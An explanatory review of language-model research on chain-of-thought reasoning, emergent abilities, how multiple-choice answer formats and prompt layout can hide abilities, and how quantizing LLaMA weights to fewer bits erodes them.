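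*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

When the solved example in the prompt gave only a final answer, the model replied 27. When the example also showed its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

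To answer directly, the model has to subtract 20, hold the result in its internal activity and add 6 before it writes a number. If it writes the intermediate result, "3", first, it can read that digit back and only has to add 6.

There are other possible explanations for the improvement, and the researchers tested three of them on GSM8K, the set of school word problems:

- The chain might help because it gives the model more tokens to process. They had the model write a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. Scores were about the same as with direct answers.
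- The chain might remind the model of relevant knowledge. They had the model write its reasoning after the answer, which also did not help.
- The chain might help only because it contains the right equation. Writing just the equation helped on problems with one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where the wording is often too complicated to turn into an equation at once.

The model therefore seems to use the intermediate results it writes. The researchers also read 50 of the chains of thought that led the largest LaMDA model to a correct answer on GSM8K, and the reasoning was correct in all but two.

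### Why written steps allow longer calculations

A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. This limits how many dependent steps the network can complete before it writes a token. Suppose the limit is ten, and a calculation has 50 steps that each need the previous result. The network can't complete the calculation if it has to answer at once. If it writes down every intermediate result, it needs to do only one step per token.

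*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. It represents a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two earlier values. For each token, the network finds a gate's two inputs in the text so far, computes the gate's output and writes it down. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore carry out any calculation of T gates by writing about T tokens, although it must be slightly wider for longer inputs. The proof also explains why dots don't help, since a dot doesn't record a result.

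How much a model writes before answering affects what it can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what a transformer can compute with different numbers of intermediate tokens. The last column gives the number of intermediate tokens for a 1,000-token input, ignoring constant factors.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n | What they add | For n = 1,000 |
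|---|---|---|
| log n | little or nothing | 10 |
| n | following any process with a fixed number of possible states, one input symbol at a time | 1,000 |
| n² | finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links | 1 million |
| any fixed power of n | every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others | up to astronomical |

With no limit on the length of the chain, transformers can simulate any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

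Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, a task like following a ball under five shuffled cups. Transformers that answered directly mostly scored around 20%, which is what guessing one of five positions would give. Those that wrote down the arrangement after each step solved the task.

Written steps also give a network more information during training, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These networks did worse, so reading the results back matters. Shallow networks trained this way still did well on moderately long inputs when the task was to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, which a network can do largely in parallel.

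The proofs assume idealised networks, and the claims about what transformers cannot do without a chain of thought rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The proofs also concern what a network could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find. They cover inputs of unlimited length, whereas the apple problem has only two steps. A large model has more than enough layers for two steps, so its wrong answer is more likely due to what it had learned than to its depth. Still, the practical limit without written reasoning can be low, as it was for the models that added numbers in Sinha and colleagues' dictionary task.

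### The early results by model size

For their main experiment, Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and compared them with the same problems showing only the answers. The table gives scores on GSM8K. The GPT-3 models were instruction-tuned, and their sizes are the researchers' best guess.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
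| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Chains of thought lowered the scores of the small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that the method starts to help only at around 100 billion parameters. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey from the same year, repeats that figure but suggests that the quality of the pre-training text may matter as well as size.

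An ability can seem to emerge with one prompt but not with another. When LaMDA models answered MultiArith problems directly, they scored 5.8% with 420 million parameters and 7.6% with 137 billion. A tester who used only this prompt would have concluded that scale did not help. With chain-of-thought prompts, the score rose from 1.5% to 44.9% over the same range, mostly between 8 and 68 billion parameters. In 2022, Suzgun and others found the same pattern on some BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where scores improved with scale only when models wrote out their reasoning.

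To find out what larger models did better, Wei, Wang and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. It had misunderstood the problem in 20 of them and left out one step in 18. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM fixed a substantial share of every kind of error. For example, one problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger model converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

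Smaller models often failed at the arithmetic. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, scored 16.6% on a collection of simpler word problems when it answered directly and 19.1% with a chain of thought. When a program recalculated the equations in its chains, the score rose to 42.7%. A chain of thought combines several skills, and UL2 must often have set up the right calculation but got the arithmetic wrong.

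### Step-by-step reasoning without examples

Kojima and colleagues showed that a model doesn't need worked examples to write a useful chain of thought. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question. After the model wrote its reasoning, they gave it the question and that reasoning, followed by a prompt for the final answer. The table shows the results for the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3.

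| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On GSM8K, eight ordinary examples added 5 points, while the one sentence added 30. Most of what the model lacked was a reason to write out its working, though examples that also showed how to do so helped further. (The exact sentence mattered a good deal, a problem that the next section takes up.)

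Results on another task, tracking three objects through a series of swaps, fit the theory about serial steps. The model scored 31.3% when it answered directly, close to the one-third expected from guessing, and 52.4% when it reasoned step by step. But the step-by-step prompt, like worked examples, did little for small models.

### Instruction tuning

Fine-tuning can also give a model some of what solved examples would supply. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google researchers fine-tuned on many language tasks rewritten as instructions. To test the model on one type of task, they tuned it only on the other types. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model received examples. On six datasets, FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with examples by a large margin.

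Early doubts about instruction tuning in small models had a basis. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues report that it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up the models' limited capacity. The smaller models that it soon helped belonged to the T5 family, which has a different architecture.

Later work improved a model well below the 8 billion parameters at which tuning had earlier done harm. *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (2024) describes Bonito, a model that turns ordinary documents into instructions with answers. Training on data from Bonito raised the average F1 score of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters by 30.3 points. F1 rewards answers that include what they should and little else. The data was made for the subjects of the tests,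 so the tuned model is a specialist, not a model that follows any instruction.

### Does emergence come down to in-context learning?

In 2024, Lu and others argued that solved examples and instructions, which account for much of a model's score, may also explain emergence. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which mainly requires memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and others concluded that the apparent emergence of reasoning depends on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning.

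Berti and colleagues reply that the models Lu and others tested are old, and point to newer ones such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions. But a high score does not show how a model reached its answers, and OpenAI trained o3 specifically to reason, so this result addresses a somewhat different question from the one Lu and others asked.

Kojima and colleagues' results for PaLM are a more direct counterexample. PaLM had no instruction tuning and the prompt contained no examples, but adding "Let's think step by step" raised the 540-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. A large model could apparently do some multi-step reasoning without either of the two aids Lu and others tried to separate out, as long as it wrote down the steps.

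The rest of the disagreement is about what to count as an ability. Lu and others treat solved examples as a distortion of the measurement. But only stronger models can make good use of such examples, so in-context learning fits the usual definition of an emergent ability. Their result then replaces many separate emergent abilities with one underlying ability, which would make emergence simpler to study but no less real. The Basque experiments support part of this picture, since the models that lost their in-context learning also did badly on tests of other abilities. The distinction matters little when assessing what a model could help a user do, because the user can put examples in the prompt.

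### Where written reasoning helps

Chain-of-thought prompts help much more on some tasks than others. *To CoT or not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Even that small gain may overstate the benefit, because writing a chain of thought takes more computation than answering directly. A fairer comparison would give direct answers as much computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

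Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave a similar result. The largest gain on GSM8K was 66.9 points, but chains of thought made little or no difference to common-sense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Tasks outside mathematics that did benefit often contained a hidden calculation. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, for example, the model has to work out where a person ends up after following directions, which amounts to counting steps.

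This is roughly what we would expect if chains of thought mainly help with serial calculation. Sprague and colleagues tested this by splitting problems into planning (turning the question into equations or logical statements) and execution (solving them). Written reasoning mostly improved execution, and models did better still when they wrote the plan and left the solving to an ordinary program. However, chains of thought did not help overall on MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, so they don't help with every problem that has several steps.

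Writing out steps can also lead a model to get an easy question wrong. One of Kojima and colleagues' common-sense questions asks where one is likely to find a well-used toy car, with "child's room" and "house" among the options. GPT-3 correctly chose "child's room" when asked directly, but when it reasoned step by step, it wrote that a child's room is usually in a house and chose "house". Step-by-step reasoning lowered its score on the whole set of questions from 68.8% to 64.6%.

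### Models that reason without being asked

In 2022 testers had to ask for a chain of thought, but by 2024 models often wrote one without being asked. Sprague and colleagues note that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out their steps by default on reasoning problems, so to measure direct answers they had to tell models to answer immediately. They also found that prompts with worked examples did about as well as a plain request to think step by step. For GPT-3 the examples had added 8 points on GSM8K, so newer models seem to have learned during training much of what the examples used to provide.

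Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for writing chains of thought that end in right answers. Asking such a model to think step by step may not help, and may even make its answers worse. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites tests on tasks from cognitive psychology in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. Other models' scores also fell, but by less. The tests didn't include the mathematical tasks on which written reasoning helps most, so they don't show that such prompts lower scores in general.

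The prompt can still affect how long a model reasons. In the guide's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reasoned only briefly on a counting task and then usually got it wrong, while a version of ChatGPT-5 that reasoned for about 400 seconds got it right. The guide recommends telling models to "think hard". This advice rests on a few trials, but it suggests that evaluators should control the amount of reasoning as well as the wording of the prompt.

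*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a response, the model's chance of reaching the right answer if it continued from there. This chance stayed high throughout 24% of responses with a model's thinking mode off and 61% with it on. Using a larger model instead raised the share from 25% to 39%. Thinking therefore seems to help mainly by making more responses likely to succeed from the start, and less by correcting them partway through.

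The steps a model writes out may also contribute nothing to its answer. On easy datasets, the steps hardly changed the chance of success. They also had little effect when the prompt included a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. Most responses to prompts with this remark had no step that changed the chance of success by 10 points or more, while a typical response without it had at least one.

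### Was the threshold a matter of size or of training?

Nothing in the theory implies that a model needs 100 billion parameters to benefit from chains of thought. Li and colleagues' tiny networks benefited from them, and for one task a single layer is enough in principle. Small models in 2022 lacked the ability to write useful steps for many kinds of problems, and that ability depends on training.

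In early results, chains of thought raised GSM8K scores by 2.5 points for LaMDA with 68 billion parameters and by 20.3 points for PaLM with 62 billion. Although PaLM was smaller, its developers had used more than twice as much computation to train it (2.9 × 10²³ operations against 1.3 × 10²³). The difference could be explained if the threshold at which chains of thought start to help depends on pre-training loss, though the two models also had different training text. The effect also varied by task. With chains of thought, PaLM with 8 billion parameters lost 0.8 points on GSM8K but gained 4.3 on simpler word problems.

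Training a model to write steps lowers the threshold much further. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of adding eight-digit numbers helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. LaMDA began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompts on word problems at 68 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many. Part of this gap reflects the task, since addition always follows the same procedure and word problems vary. But the experiment shows that small models can also use written steps when trained to produce them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that the size needed for chain-of-thought prompting keeps shrinking as developers fine-tune models for it.

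Size still matters when the training is the same. On GSM8K, PaLM's largest version gained almost twice as much from chains of thought as the 62-billion-parameter version. Developers can train a small model on chains of thought written by a larger one, which is called distillation. If the small model then reasons well, it is large enough to have the skill, but it may not have been able to learn it without the larger model.

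The figure of 100 billion parameters therefore mostly reflected how developers trained models in 2022, when few had taught them to reason in writing. A small model that gains nothing from a chain-of-thought prompt today is not necessarily too small, since fine-tuning it on worked solutions might be enough to bring out the ability.

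## Can the answer format hide an ability?

To pass a multiple-choice test, a model has to know the answer and also report it in the form that the tester scores. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, give the example of a school question about which material makes up most of Earth's core: basalt, iron, magma or quartz. Testers can score such a question in three ways:

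- Letter scoring: the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it considers most probable.
- Full-text scoring: the prompt contains only the question. A program appends each option in turn and calculates how probable the model considers those words. The most probable option counts as the answer.
- Free generation: the prompt again contains only the question. The model writes a reply, and a program or person checks whether it says "iron".

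An invented model could get the question right under only one of them:

| Scoring | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | A 0.31, B 0.23, C 0.24, D 0.22 | A (basalt), wrong |
| Full text | basalt 0.01, iron 0.08, magma 0.05, quartz 0.002 | iron, right |
| Free generation | "molten rock" 0.12, "iron" 0.08 | "molten rock", wrong |

This model assigns iron a higher probability than the other three materials, but it cannot connect iron with the letter B. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the skill it lacks symbol binding. Free generation is hard because "iron" has to be more probable than every other possible reply.

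Full-text scoring tends to favor short answers, because long ones are usually less probable. Testers often correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length, which can change the result. For example, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.08 scores higher than a four-token answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.5 each (0.0625 in total), but after dividing by length, the longer answer scores higher. Full-text scoring also can't handle options such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

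### Letter and full-text scores

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues scored 15 models both ways, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows some of their results on MMLU and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Random guessing would get about 25% on both.

| Model | MMLU, letter | MMLU, full text | ARC-Easy, letter | ARC-Easy, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4% | 37.7% | 24.9% | 72.6% |
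| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% | 25.3% | 80.6% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3% | 40.5% | 27.0% | 78.9% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4% | 37.1% | 69.6% | 75.3% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8% | 60.7% | 97.7% | 89.6% |

Falcon-7B got four-fifths of the school science questions right when it was scored on the full text of the answers. A tester who used only the answer letters would have concluded that it could not answer school science questions.

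Size does not explain which models can use letters, since StableLM2 is the smallest model in the table. Training probably does. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, note that StableLM2's developers rewrote some of its pre-training text to resemble question answering, and that the newer OLMo's pre-training included instruction data. The newer OLMo beats the older one by 26 points on MMLU with letters but by only 2 points with full text. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have been in answering multiple-choice questions. (Full-text scores also level off in stronger models, so the 2 points could understate how much more the newer model knows.)

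Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used a test that requires no knowledge to isolate symbol binding, the ability to match an answer to its letter. The prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. When asked to write the colour, every model was always right, but some could not reliably give its letter. Many others gave the letter almost perfectly but did much worse on MMLU, so their mistakes there came from the questions rather than the letter format.

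Scoring by answer letter can also hide an ability in newer models. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without solved examples. The models averaged 63.6% on MMLU with letters and 40.1% with full text. But on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full text. Lee and colleagues suggest that full-text scoring suits HellaSwag because pre-training teaches models to continue passages. Adding up to ten solved examples narrowed such gaps but often didn't close them.

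### Do demanding formats hurt small models more?

A child may fail a test because she does not understand the question. Psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands affect weak language models more than strong ones. They tested four abilities in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using an easier and a more demanding format for each ability.

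In the easier format of the grammar test, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding format, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. For predicting the last word of a passage, they measured the word's probability either directly or after asking the model what word was likely to come next. In the other two tests, which used patterns of digits and trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the model either chose between given answers or had to write its own.

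The gap between the two formats generally shrank as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for every ability except the trick questions, though the gaps for the Pythia models changed little with size. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction. In both cases, the easier format revealed the ability earlier in training.

Guessing could produce part of this result. A model that knows nothing will get some questions right when it chooses between given answers but almost none when it has to write its own, so the gap will be large even if no ability is hidden. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% in both formats, but its result was only just significant (p = 0.046). Word prediction gives the clearest evidence because the researchers compared the probability of the right word instead of counting right answers.

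### Small changes to the prompt

The layout of a prompt can change a model's score. In 2024, Sclar and others varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), these changes shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points and GPT-3.5's by up to 56. These are extreme cases, but GPT-3.5's median spread across 53 tasks was still 6.4 points. Wording can also change scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test on which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with the worst prompt and about 55% with the best.

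Later studies still find that prompt formatting has large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between solved examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks with five prompt layouts. Some models were much more sensitive to layout than others, and the differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring program could find an answer in the reply. A correct answer that the program cannot find counts as wrong, so some of this sensitivity does not reflect the model's ability.

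Neither problem always occurs. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports no unreadable answers in its tests of Gemma 4, a recent Google model. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues changed the punctuation, the wording and three of the five solved examples in their prompts, and the scores of five models on three tests moved by at most 2.8 points. The changes may have mattered so little because all the prompts were natural and their examples were carefully chosen.

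### How much of the MMLU threshold comes from the format?

Testers almost always score MMLU by the letter of the answer a model chooses. Du and colleagues' models rose above chance at a loss of about 2.2, which may therefore be partly the point at which they learned to answer with letters.

The most direct evidence comes from the training of OLMo-7B-0424. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues found that the model's MMLU score with letter answers stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, while its score with full-text answers to the same questions was already above chance. The letter score then rose and overtook the full-text score.

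Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues produced a similar pattern by changing only the format. They compared models trained with the same amount of computation, some released before November 2023 and some after. With full-text scoring, the two groups differed by about a point at most on ARC and HellaSwag. When they rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, the newer models scored 12 points higher on ARC and 11 points higher on HellaSwag.

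They also fine-tuned 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. Many older models that had scored at chance on MMLU then scored well above it, and the newer models' 7-point lead almost disappeared. With more of this fine-tuning, the jump in scores gradually disappeared, and improvement became visible in much smaller models. The fine-tuning data was tiny compared with the pre-training text, so it probably did not teach the older models most of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

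The format explanation fits several of Du and colleagues' results. A continuous metric such as the Brier score can't reveal knowledge that a model can't express in letters, so the threshold would remain when they changed the metric. MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval could share a threshold because both require the model to answer with a letter. Choosing a letter also seems to involve much the same parts of a network whatever the subject. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the same layer of one OLMo model largely determined the letter on both the colour test and HellaSwag.

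But the answer format can't explain most of the eventual rise in scores. In Gu, Tafjord and colleagues' comparison, the models that were near chance on MMLU when answering by letter scored 31% to 42% when using the full text of the answers, while Llama3-70B scored 80% by letter. Even the 31% may overstate what the weakest model knew, because a right answer can be more natural English than the wrong ones. Scoring the options without the question would show how much of the result comes from such cues.

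RACE, the test with questions about a passage, is another difficulty for the format explanation. It is also multiple choice, but Du and colleagues' models improved on it from the earliest checkpoints. If the models answered RACE with letters, they had learned the format well before their loss reached 2.2, and the MMLU threshold must have another cause. The best way to settle the question would be to score the same checkpoints on MMLU using the full text of the answers instead of letters.

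GSM8K has a threshold at about the same loss as MMLU, but its answers are not letter choices, so symbol binding cannot explain it. A more likely cause is that the model must get several steps right in a row. Fine-tuning helped older models on GSM8K too, and removed a 19-point gap between older and newer ones. However, the fine-tuning data consisted of about 600,000 mathematics examples, which could have taught the models how to solve such problems as well as how to present the answers. The similar thresholds on MMLU and GSM8K may therefore be a coincidence.

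### What a score at chance shows

A score at chance under one prompt shows only that the model failed with that prompt. Running the colour test in the same format can help narrow down why. If the model fails that too, its original score is not evidence of what it knows about the subject. If it passes, the letters are probably not why it failed.

Failure under many prompts is stronger evidence that the ability is missing, provided the prompts make different demands. Twenty wordings that all require the model to answer with a letter may be less informative than two prompts, one requiring a letter and the other the full text of the answer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues recommend scoring each model both ways and reporting the better result, a rule that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows.

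Reporting the best score from many prompts carries the opposite risk of overstating ability, because one prompt may score well by luck. Suppose a model guesses independently under each of 20 prompts on a test of 100 questions with four options. Its best score will be about 33% on average, compared with the 25% expected from any single prompt. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

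Light fine-tuning can teach a model the answer format. If a model is fine-tuned to answer history questions with letters and its chemistry score then rises well above chance, it probably already knew some chemistry. If the fine-tuning data also covers chemistry, the model may have learned chemistry from it. One way to check, used in *How2Everything* (2026), is to give the same further training to checkpoints from different stages of pre-training. If the training taught only a format, weak checkpoints should gain about as much as strong ones. In the paper's tests of Olmo 3 7B on writing instructions for practical tasks, the gains depended on how far pre-training had progressed, so format alone could not explain them.

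A model that stays at chance after fine-tuning is more likely to lack the ability, but a few dozen examples may be too few to rule it out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it generally took a significant amount of fine-tuning to remove differences in how prepared models were. Even if a model fails after fine-tuning, the ability may still be close to emerging. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses weak models' responses to fine-tuning to forecast when stronger models will succeed without it.

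## At what precision do abilities disappear, and why?

Quantization greatly reduces the memory a model needs, often with little loss of ability. LLaMA-30B, for example, takes up 65 GiB at 16 bits per weight and 20 GiB at 4 bits. Models usually keep nearly all their abilities at 4 bits. They lose most of them by 2 bits with ordinary rounding methods, but better methods or training designed for low precision can prevent this.

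### Fewer bits, wider steps

With b bits, a weight can take only 2^b values. The simplest method spaces these values evenly between the smallest and the largest weight, so the step from one value to the next is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

Each weight then moves to the nearest allowed value. Suppose the weights run from −1.5 to 1.5. At 4 bits there are 16 allowed values, 0.2 apart, so a weight of 0.04 becomes 0.1. At 2 bits there are only four (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5), so the same weight becomes 0.5. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so 2-bit rounding makes many unimportant weights as large as important ones.

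If the original weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, the average squared error is step²/12. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes the steps five times as wide and the squared error 25 times as large:

| Bits | Allowed values | Step | Squared error, relative to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25 |

One unusually large weight would widen the steps for all the others, so developers usually divide the weights into small groups and calculate a step size for each group. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Ruikang Liu, Yuxuan Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of 128. Storing a 16-bit step size for each group adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

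### Protecting a layer's output

Rounding every weight to the nearest value is not always best, because the rest of the network only sees the layer's output. GPTQ, a widely used post-training method, runs a small sample of text through the model and looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Here W stands for the layer's original weights and X for its inputs on the sample text.

Suppose a layer computes 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂, where both inputs usually have the same value x, and its weights must be rounded to whole numbers. The output should then be 0.8x, but rounding each weight separately gives 0. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Here it rounds the first weight down to 0, raises the second to 0.8, and then rounds that up to 1. The output is now x, so the error is 0.2x instead of 0.8x.

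A compressed model with a smaller total error across its layers can still perform worse than one with a larger total. Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, cites this finding from work on a method called EvoPress. This is probably because some errors in a layer's output affect the final prediction far more than others of the same size.

Some methods also quantize activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. This is harder because of outlier dimensions, a few positions where the activations are much larger than elsewhere. If ordinary activations lie between −1 and 1 but one dimension reaches 60, 8 bits with a single step size give steps 0.24 wide. The ordinary activations are then rounded to only eight or nine distinct values, about as many as 3 bits can represent.

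Newer methods remove the outliers before rounding. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) lists two that use rotation, QuaRot and SpinQuant. Rotating the activations can spread a single value of 60 over 4,096 dimensions, so it contributes only about 0.94 to each. These methods apply the opposite rotation to the weights, which leaves the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding errors.

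### LLaMA at 16, 8, 4 and 2 bits

Peiyu Liu, Zikang Liu and colleagues published the founding study of quantization and emergent abilities, *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models*, in 2023. They used GPTQ to round the weights of four LLaMA models without retraining, and tested in-context learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and instruction following. The table gives the models' scores on GSM8K, with worked solutions in the prompt, and on MMLU, with five solved examples. The 65-billion-parameter model did not fit on their graphics processor at 16 or 8 bits.

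| Model | GSM8K, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | MMLU, 16 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13.1% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 3.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 16.4% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% | 45.9% | 14.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 34.7% | 34.7% | 35.4% | 0.2% | 58.4% | 57.3% | 26.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | – | – | 48.5% | 0.8% | – | 63.0% | 22.6% |

At 4 bits, the models lost at most about one point. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points on GSM8K, which is probably noise. At 2 bits, no model solved even 1% of GSM8K problems. The study did not test 3 bits, so its results don't show where between 4 and 2 bits the abilities disappeared.

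For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits was the best choice. LLaMA-13B at 4 bits takes up 8.6 GiB and scored 45.9% on MMLU. LLaMA-7B at 16 bits takes up 13.9 GiB and scored 35.2%, and LLaMA-30B at 2 bits takes up 12.2 GiB and scored 26.1%.

The loss changed along with the abilities. On Wikipedia text, LLaMA-30B's loss was 1.41 at 16 bits, 1.44 at 4 bits and 3.22 at 2 bits. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 1.74 at 16 bits to 8.28 at 2 bits, not far below the roughly 10.4 of an untrained model. Rounding to 2 bits reversed most of the reduction in loss that LLaMA-7B had gained from pre-training, so we would expect it to lose the abilities as well.

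### Scores far below chance

Peiyu Liu and colleagues describe the 2-bit results as near-random, but LLaMA-7B's 3.8% on MMLU is far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always answered with one of the four letters could score that low only by systematically avoiding the right answers. LLaMA-7B probably failed to give a valid letter on most questions. If its valid answers were all guesses, about 15% of its replies were valid (a quarter of 15% is 3.8%). The same calculation gives 59% for LLaMA-13B.

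The sample answers in the paper fit this. Asked an economics question, LLaMA-7B at 2 bits replied "4 1 and, a", LLaMA-13B replied "C. 1, 2,", and only LLaMA-30B answered with just a letter.

This changes the meaning of another of their findings. Adding five solved examples raised LLaMA-30B's 2-bit score on MMLU from 3.7% to 26.1%, which is about what guessing would give. They conclude that examples can greatly improve a low-bit model's performance, but the examples got the model to answer in the right format, and the score doesn't show that it knew any of the answers.

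The damage was easier to see in the models' solutions to GSM8K problems. One problem is to find the total number of letters in two names, and the correct answer is 13. At 2 bits, LLaMA-7B wrote gibberish. LLaMA-13B repeated "The answer is 15". LLaMA-30B restated the problem in good English, then wrote that 6 − 4 = 4. Peiyu Liu and colleagues count this last solution as a correct chain of reasoning with a wrong result, which seems generous, since the problem does not require that subtraction.

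### Which weights matter, and what fine-tuning restores

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. When Peiyu Liu and colleagues rounded everything to 2 bits, LLaMA-7B scored 3.8% on MMLU and LLaMA-13B scored 14.8%. Keeping the feed-forward networks at 16 bits raised those scores to 22.5% and 28.6%. They conclude that the feed-forward networks matter most.

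That comparison favours the feed-forward networks because they hold about two-thirds of LLaMA's weights. Keeping them at 16 bits brings the average to about 11 bits per weight, far above 2. The resulting 22.5% accuracy is still below chance, so most of what the model regained was the ability to reply with a letter.

The researchers got higher scores with less memory when they kept only the last matrix of each feed-forward network (the down projection) and two of the four attention matrices at 16 bits than when they kept whole feed-forward networks at 16 bits. In LLaMA-7B, the down projections are also where most of the outlier dimensions occur. In a separate experiment, the researchers rounded activations to 8 bits, first leaving out the outlier dimensions and then including the one that affected the most layers. Rounding that one dimension noticeably worsened chain-of-thought reasoning and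 perplexity, and it hurt LLaMA-13B more than LLaMA-7B.

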